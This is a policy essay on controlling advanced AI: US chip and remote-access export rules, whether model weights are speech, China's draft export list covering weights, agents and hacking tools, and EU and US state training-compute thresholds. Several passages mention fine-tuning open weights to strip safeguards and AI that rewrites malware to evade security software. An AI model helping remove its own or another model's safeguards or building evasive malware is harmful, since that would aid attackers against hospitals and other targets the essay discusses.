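An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, large amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The threshold is an aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly 16,000, and about 750 H100s reach the threshold.

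The obligation continues after the sale. A data centre in Malaysia that buys chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents the chips to a Chinese company above the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold had 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

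At full speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations on 16-bit numbers and about five months to perform 10²⁵, and real training is slower. The threshold therefore leaves Chinese customers enough capacity to run models and train modest ones, while covering the clusters that a frontier developer needs. A customer could still rent smaller amounts from several data centres. BIS partly anticipated this and added up the capacity of "linked" data centres, those that share resources or workloads. Unlinked data centres are less useful for one large training run but work well for answering users' requests.

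Chips are more practical to control than weights. A few companies make them, they are bulky, and a buyer cannot copy them. An AI developer also needs chips every day, so a government that learns something new can cut off supply or access later, which it cannot do once stolen weights have left the country.

But while a control on chips slows down Chinese developers who want to train their own frontier models, it does not prevent an American company from sending its weights abroad. The control list has had no entry specifically for weights since November 2026. A chip control also does little to limit the use of a copy that has already reached the wrong hands, because the 2-terabyte model in the example runs on about 25 chips, one-thirtieth of the number at which the rule begins to apply.

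### What publication ends

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can no longer control them by regulating a single holder. Thousands of people may download the file within days, and each can pass it on. A court can order the developer and the websites hosting the file to remove it, but nobody can withdraw the model from its users the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

The developer also cannot restore safeguards that users have removed by fine-tuning. It can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model have no reason to install it.

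The decision to publish weights also rests on uncertain evidence and cannot be reversed. Testers may find before release that a model cannot write working exploits, and someone with better tools may find a year later that it can. The provider of a hosted model can then tighten access, but anyone who has a copy of published weights can keep using them.

Users see advantages in the same permanence. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* recounts how, at the G7 summit after the Fable 5 shutdown, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. A French hospital with a downloaded model avoids that risk and can keep patient data on its own computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that open models let many more people test them for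 weaknesses and make the market less concentrated. A ban on publication would remove these benefits along with the risks.

### The head start for defenders

How much a ban would achieve depends partly on how soon an open model of similar ability appears anyway. *Beyond the Binary* reports that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI found open-weight models trailing the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected the gap to shrink quickly. AISI judged from published test results that the strongest open systems of summer 2025 were already close behind the best closed ones.

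More recent figures come from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates Chinese models. National Law Review reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which is about six months older. The same month, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, and Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3's weights.

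These estimates measure different things, so together they don't show a steady decline. Epoch's range covers separate tasks, CAISI compares overall ability, and a leaderboard reflects only the tasks its operators chose. None of them directly measures the lag in hacking. The best recent estimate of the lag in general ability is six to eight months, and the lag in finding software flaws could be shorter or longer.

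The lag gives defenders time to use a capable model that most attackers cannot. Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to selected companies and institutions in April 2026. If open models followed at the general pace, one of equal ability would appear between October and December 2026. By then, the selected companies would need to have found the flaws in their software, written the repairs and persuaded customers to install them. AI speeds up the first two steps far more than the last. A hospital with an old scanner may wait months for the manufacturer to approve an update, while an attacker can study the published repair to find the flaw.

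The head start also matters less against a government that has its own closed models or can steal someone else's. Theft would cut a six-month lag to the 27 minutes it takes to copy the file. This is the best argument for the Diffusion Rule's secure storage requirement, because protecting the newest weights preserves most of the defenders' head start even if open models catch up within a year.

### Whether weights are speech

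The US government could stop publication itself only by requiring developers to get permission before they release weights. The First Amendment makes that difficult if weights count as speech, because courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government restrictions that block speech before it is published. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when US export law treated strong encryption software much like a weapon.

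Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. It found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for their decisions and did not give applicants proper access to a court. The panel left open whether the same protection would cover object code.

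*Bernstein* offers an argument but no binding precedent. The full appeals court withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before it could.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for his students. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter that contained such code, but required a licence for the electronic version. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers exchange ideas in it. But it added that the government may regulate the function code performs if the government has a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more expression than necessary. A year later, another appeals court applied similar reasoning to a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs and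 upheld an order against posting it.

Weights fit these cases poorly. A programmer can read Snuffle, but nobody can learn what an author meant by reading 2 trillion numbers that no human chose one by one. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues on this ground that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. An article on the legal site Lawfare similarly defends a hypothetical limit on transmitting weights, on the ground that it would apply because of the dangerous capabilities the weights enable, whatever they might express. Courts have upheld limits of that kind even for source code.

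Another Lawfare article makes the opposing case that language models are a form of pure speech, because developers build them from an enormous amount of human expression and the models reproduce its patterns. A restriction would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. This argument seems too broad, since a company can make a product out of speech without the product itself expressing anything. Researchers do study weights and share them to support their findings, so some releases have a better claim to protection than others. A law that also stopped researchers from publishing papers on how to train a model would restrict speech on any view.

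In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections even before that question is settled. With those protections, a court that later decides weights are speech would not need to strike down the whole system for the reasons that defeated the government in *Bernstein*.

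The Supreme Court set out what such protections require in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It held that the censor must, within a short, fixed time, either grant the licence or go to court. The censor must also prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must rule promptly. For model weights, this would mean that the government has to publish a standard for refusal, meet a deadline, and justify its decision to a judge. Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 included no such standard, deadline or court review.

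The deadline would be hard to set. Testers may need weeks to find out what a model can do, and a developer that waits for them may lose its lead to a competitor. If the deadline is short, officials will have to approve models they don't yet understand or refuse them on little evidence. A longer deadline begins to resemble the delay that *Freedman* forbids.

Courts have not always stopped the publication of secrets, even though it cannot be undone, so the government might not win an exception for weights on that ground alone. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case a few months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information.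 An order against one developer's weights could become pointless in the same way once another developer published a comparable model.

### Where an export control can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints, the places where a government can block or restrict the spread of something. This changes the question from whether weights are a suitable target to when a government can reach them, and in whose hands.

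Once a model's weights are published, the most visible targets for regulation are the companies that host copies. Many users prefer to rent a model on someone else's servers, and regulators can find and fine the business that owns those servers. In September 2026, Lawfare described US proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

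A hosting ban would be enforceable, but it would mostly affect law-abiding users, since a criminal could rent chips from someone who doesn't ask what they are for. Requiring hosts to check their customers would do less damage. But Just Security argues that requiring developers to check everyone who downloads a model would destroy the open access that defines open-weight models, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

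The November 2026 chip rule may make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to train its next open model, but it cannot affect the weights of models already released. It would therefore affect cybersecurity only after a delay, and only if the laboratory could not get enough computing power from Chinese or smuggled chips.

Weights are easiest to control before publication, while the developer still holds the only copies. A US licence requirement could work at that stage against an American developer, subject to the First Amendment. Z.ai and Moonshot are Chinese companies, so the Chinese government is best placed to stop them from publishing their next models. But *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) presents China's support for open weights as partly a way to exploit the lack of US legal tools for regulating published weights.

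## Weights, agents and hacking ability together: China's draft export list

The Chinese government has begun to claim the power over its own developers that Washington lacks. On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including the weights of large models, agents, and tools for finding software flaws or writing malicious code. The ministries would ban the export of six of the 23 and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

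Unlike Lutnick's letter, which named two products, the Chinese draft describes technical characteristics, so a developer can at least try to work out in advance whether the rule covers its model.

### A draft list and a duty already in force

The list is not yet law. The ministries took comments until 15 November. Analyses posted on 17 and 20 November still described it as a proposal, one by Jincheng Tongda & Neal and the other by the American firm Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

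At the pace of the last two revisions, the AI entries would become law between about May and October 2027, possibly with different thresholds. The ministries opened the previous consultation on 2 January 2025 (Xinhua, *China solicits public opinion on adjustment of tech export ban catalog*, 2025) and adopted the changes with immediate effect on 15 July (*关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告*, 2025). The revision before that took about a year, from late 2022 to December 2023. Lawyers at Han Kun found that its final version narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on frontier technology after industry commented (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024).

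A duty to register took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised list takes effect, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. It also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

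ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no interim register of this kind in earlier revisions, and interprets this one as a way to collect data before the ministries decide what to license. It also connects the trigger for foreign control with Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the Chinese government had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new list, the government could stop such a sale by refusing an export licence.

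Registration is separate from licensing, so in principle a company can register and then export even a technology that the ministries propose to ban, unless the existing list or another law forbids it. But Akin calls the range of activities that require registration "unsettled", and exporters have to judge for themselves whether their activities are covered.

### Compute and parameters

The draft covers the "core technology" of large models, which means the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. A company would need a licence to export any of these if the model used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten.

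No released Chinese model met the compute test as of 20 October. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The United States used the same threshold in the Diffusion Rule.

According to the same data, four Chinese models meet the parameter test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above 1 trillion parameters, but none above 2 trillion. The test will soon cover more models, since Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

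The parameter test can cover large models that are trained with too little compute to meet the compute test. Many Chinese laboratories are short of chips and use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, which is about 2.9 × 10¹¹ per token for LongCat-2.0. At that rate, its training would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 350 trillion tokens, compared with about 10 trillion for a model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token.

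Parameters are also easier to check than compute, because an inspector can count them in the file itself.

But a developer chooses the number of parameters, and can stay just under the threshold with 1.99 trillion. It could also prune a model of 2.1 trillion parameters until the exported copy falls below the threshold, with little loss of ability. Size is also a poor guide to danger, because a smaller model trained on better data may be better at hacking.

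A separate entry covers models according to their training data. The ministries would ban the export of models that companies train on China's "core data" and then offer as a service. They would require a licence for those trained on "important data", which the cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal list model size and training data as separate entries, so a small model could need a licence because of its training data alone, although The Straits Times reported the rule as if a model had to be both large and trained on important data. Models whose training included no more than 0.1 per cent important data, a share that only the developer can readily know, would be exempt from the licence requirement if they meet further conditions.

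### A place in the top ten

The third test applies to a model at a "global leading level", which a note in the draft defines as ranking in the global top ten. According to ChinaTalk's translation, the ranking can come from mainstream testing organisations, Chinese or foreign, or from large industrial platforms. It can be based on overall performance, specialised abilities, the number of calls users make to the model, safety, training efficiency "or others".

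LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, too few to meet the second test. The technology site 快科技 reported in *全国产算力跑通！零NVIDIA含量* (2026) that it was not the strongest model available and trailed Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent. Yet before its official launch it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Meituan was offering it anonymously at the time, as "Owl Alpha", so an official reading the ranking would not have known whose model it was. If OpenRouter counts as a large industrial platform, popularity alone would have put LongCat-2.0 under control.

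A model's ranking can also change without the exporter doing anything. Suppose a Chinese model ranks eleventh on a leaderboard when its developer agrees to deliver the weights to a hospital in Lyon. Before delivery, an American company withdraws a higher-ranked model, as Anthropic did in June, and the Chinese model moves up to tenth. Akin notes that the test applies at the time of export, so the developer now needs a licence for an unchanged file. If a rival released a higher-ranked model the following week, the developer might no longer need one.

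The developer would also have to know which rankings count, but the draft names none, and ranking organisations often disagree because they use different tests. Since one top-ten place on one measure is enough, a cautious developer would have to watch every prominent leaderboard or apply for licences it may not need. The safety measure is especially odd because a developer could come under control by improving its safeguards enough to reach the top ten.

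A ranking stays current as models improve, whereas a fixed number becomes outdated, as the American supercomputer threshold did. But a ranking doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. If fifty models could write working malware, only the top ten would need licences under this test, and those ten would need them even if no model could write it. The ministry could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing a dated list of the models that count, although it would then be naming models, as Lutnick did.

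### Agents and hacking tools

The draft would control agents separately from the models that run them. One entry would require a licence for agent technology for planning tasks, using tools, coordinating several agents and making strategic decisions, above certain thresholds. Another would ban the export of agents that reach a "high-performance level" and are "specially or mainly" for critical information infrastructure, defence, core government work or similarly sensitive settings. The quoted wording is translated from *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

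An exporter could apply the part about use fairly easily. A company that builds an agent to run power stations knows what the agent is for, and a general office assistant does not become an infrastructure agent just because one power company buys it.

Performance is harder to measure. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the measures for agents include the depth of the tasks they can carry out, their accuracy, their success rate and their ability to operate computer systems. A success rate depends on how many attempts the tester allows. If an agent succeeds in 70 per cent of single attempts and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three attempts about 97 per cent of the time. The same agent would therefore fall below a 90 per cent threshold if the test allowed one attempt and above it if the test allowed three. A company that tests its own product has a reason to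 choose the procedure that gives the lower score.

The draft list also has two entries for hacking ability. Exporting AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would need a licence, which Jincheng Tongda & Neal attribute to its use in both defence and attack. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and keeps altering it to evade security software, if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A commerce ministry spokesperson warned that such technology could threaten "the shared security of humanity" in the hands of non-state groups, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

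This division is more precise than a control on a whole model. Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to find and fix flaws in code, which resembles the activity that would need a licence. The short program that demonstrated one flaw is very different from malware that rewrites itself to escape detection, but a general-purpose model may be able to write both. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to check a product's actual functions and intended purpose as well as its technical scores, because its name does not determine which entry applies.

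The condition about sensitive targets narrows the ban less than it seems to. Government offices use much of the same software as companies, so malware that can infect an ordinary company's computers can often infect a ministry's. Security firms also generate altered malware to test whether their products detect it, and the ban could cover the tools they use for this, depending on where the thresholds lie.

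Akin mentions thresholds for the agent and hacking entries but gives figures only for some others. Deepfake detectors, for example, would need a licence if they had at least 98 per cent accuracy and recall (the share of all fakes that the detector finds). Even with an exact figure, the exporter can still choose which test to use. A detector may find 99 per cent of last year's fakes but far fewer of those from a new video generator.

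### Using a model and holding a copy

In a question-and-answer statement, the commerce ministry explained how it would treat different ways of selling a model abroad. The technology site IT之家 reproduced the statement in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry looks at whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A foreign customer who uses a model through an API, a website or an app receives answers but no copy of the model, so the model is not exported. Installing the model on servers abroad is an export. If the Chinese company keeps the model on its own cloud abroad, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control, the licence can be automatic.

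Lutnick's letter, as Anthropic read it, treated remote use as an export too:

| What happens | Chinese draft | US letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A customer abroad uses the model over an API | No licence | Licence |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic | Licence |
| A customer abroad runs the model on its own servers | Licence | Licence |
| A foreign engineer works with the weights inside the country | Apparently no licence | Licence |

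The Chinese approach is much easier to enforce. A developer knows when it sends a file abroad, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign.

Whether it is the right line depends on the control's purpose. ChinaTalk thinks the entries on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and the cyber entries mainly to protect state security. A ban on handing over copies suits the first purpose but does less to prevent attacks. A criminal abroad can use a hosted Chinese model to find flaws in a hospital's software without having a copy, and the developer needs no export licence to serve him. API access also makes distillation possible.

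The American approach covers both of these cases, but it also restricts every harmless foreign user. It still doesn't cover attackers who are American or pose as Americans.

The ministry also exempts "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device, which does not fit the logic of its line because the user then holds a copy. The likely reason is that a version small enough for a phone reveals much less than the full model and can do much less, but a company would need to know how small a model must be to qualify. The ministry gave these answers about restricted large models, so they do not settle whether a foreign client could use a banned malicious-code tool over an API. They also describe the rules after the final list takes effect, so it is somewhat unclear whether API contracts need registration now.

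The draft would make it easier for customers abroad to use a Chinese model as a service than to get their own copy. A French hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers would need its Chinese supplier to obtain a licence, while a hospital willing to send the data to the supplier's servers would not. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the biotechnology entries also separate an underlying capability from the services built on it.

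### Models that are already public

The controls do not cover AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, which removes much of the parameter test's immediate effect. Foreign companies can keep using the published weights of Kimi K3, which Science and Technology Daily described as the largest open-source model in the world. Moonshot would still need a licence to export the parts it has kept private. ChinaTalk points out that developers of open-weight models usually withhold their training code and the software that prepares their data.

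The exclusion for public technology is harder to apply to altered versions of a model. Suppose a Chinese company fine-tunes Kimi K3 on its own data and sends the result to a bank in Singapore. The original weights are public, but the new ones are not, and the model still has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is unclear whether the company needs a licence.

Publishing a new model counts as an export, but it qualifies for an automatic licence, and the ministry says such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company files. As under the Diffusion Rule, a developer would therefore find it easier to give the weights to everyone than to one foreign customer. But unlike BIS, the Chinese ministry would receive a filing before each release of a restricted model. It could later slow approvals or stop granting them automatically.

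ChinaTalk notes that this possibility gives developers a reason to publish large models before the list takes effect, because a model that is public by then stays outside the controls. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, describes the uncertainty the list creates for Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Qwen. They can keep the versions they have downloaded, but they cannot count on receiving the next ones.

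The exclusion also applies to banned technologies. A Chinese company could not lawfully publish a malware generator that meets the thresholds, because automatic licences are available only for restricted technology. But if someone published it anyway, the export control would no longer cover it.

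## Training compute: the thresholds in EU and US state law

The EU and three US states use training compute as their main test, while China's draft uses it as one of three alternative tests for a large model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million a year in revenue. These laws use compute as a proxy for what a model can do, so they work only as well as compute predicts a model's capabilities.

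### Counting the operations

Developers usually estimate training compute with the rule of thumb applied to LongCat-2.0 above:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs on each active parameter for each token. The computer multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

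Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but below the US state threshold. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on the same data takes 2.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both. The larger model would reach the US threshold of 10²⁶ only if it were trained on about 42 trillion tokens.

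A developer can also calculate training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run. A large training run might achieve 40 per cent of its chips' peak speed, and at that rate 16,000 H100s perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 66 days. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers both methods. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates can also use the hardware method to check a developer's figure without seeing the model.

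The formula leaves out some of the computing used in training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, and generating those attempts also takes computing. All three state laws expressly count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The AI Act's recitals also count the computing used to generate artificial training data.

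### A presumption that the provider can contest

The legal test in the EU is capability, and compute is only evidence of it. A general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text consolidated to 27 July 2026). The Commission's *General FAQ* explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act defines systemic risk, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, as a risk that is specific to such capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on the model.

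A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Once the model crosses the threshold, the provider must also test it, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, these extra duties end when it informs the provider. Arguing does not delay the duties, which apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold.

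A provider's case for release from the duties gets stronger each year because its model is compared with the most advanced models. A model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations might have ranked among the best in 2024 and fallen well behind by 2026, though it can still do as much damage as before.

The Commission can also correct errors in the other direction by designating a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes a large effect on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore designate the 30-billion-parameter model above if it proved as good at hacking as the leading models, but only after someone discovered that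 ability. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. Article 52(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class.

The guidelines use a similar method for the much broader class of general-purpose models, whose providers have lighter duties. The starting conditions are 10²³ operations of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations meets both conditions, but it isn't general-purpose if it can do little else.

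These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines do not bind providers or the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

### When someone else changes the model

Companies often fine-tune other developers' models, and it would be unreasonable to give each of them a provider's full duties. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that this rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. If the original developer keeps training its model, it legally remains the same model.

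For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 5 trillion tokens of further training. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of medical text uses 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, one five-thousandth of that amount. Modifiers often can't find out how much compute the original model took. In that case, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

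A modifier that exceeds the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model poses a systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties.

The rule exempts both the hospital and a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Removing them takes very little computing and could matter more to an attacker than trillions of tokens of further training. A rule based on what the modification does, rather than how much computing it took, would cover this company, but everyone else who modifies a model would have to test it to find out whether the rule applied to them.

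### From a veto to three state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which attached much heavier duties to a compute threshold. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

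Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53, a much narrower bill, as an attempt to carry out the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so his objection applies to it too. In the bill's findings, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. SB 53 was a compromise that kept most of the SB 1047 trigger criticized in the veto but reduced the duties.

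Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer and must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer, one whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments at each release. The law gives California no power to delay a release or prescribe a filter. If Fable 5 was above the threshold, the state could have demanded these documents from Anthropic in June 2026, but it could not have decided how many coding requests the classifier should block.

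New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one whose compute costs exceeded $100 million in total (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). It also covered smaller models made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). It also removed the separate provision on distilled models (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

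Illinois copied both tests in SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Illinois went further than the other states by requiring an annual independent third-party audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result.

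| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Way to contest coverage | Argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities | None in the law | None in the law | None in the law |
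| Start | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; risk plan and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum main penalty | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

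Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are in practice a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. The fines are small for these companies. A first penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest developer that could owe it.

The state laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw and then breaks into one hospital himself, the attack does not count.

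The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". The states therefore measure uplift against books and websites, and a danger still counts even if every laboratory's model poses it. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that other models found the same flaws, but that comparison wouldn't help a developer use this exclusion.

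### Where compute and capability part

As training methods improve, models need less compute to reach the same ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Under their range of 5 to 14 months per halving, that drop would take between 17 months and nearly four years. They measured how well models predict text, so the rate for hacking ability could differ.

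Distillation is a quicker way to improve a model while staying below the EU threshold. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of answers and a developer adds them to the training data of the 30-billion-parameter model. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the answers takes 8 × 10²³ operations. Training on them takes another 1.8 × 10²³. The total for the small model rises from 2.7 × 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²⁴, still far below the threshold. This total includes the operations used to generate the synthetic data, but not the 3.6 × 10²⁵ used to train the larger model that produced it.

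The EU guidelines partly address this when the same company makes both models. Smaller variants of a general-purpose model still count as general-purpose if the larger model met the test, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). But a competitor that collects the larger model's answers through an API and trains on them is training its own model. New York's original $5 million provision was aimed at this gap.

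Training compute does not include any extra computing done when the model is used. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many operations on the same question and may solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its training compute does not change.

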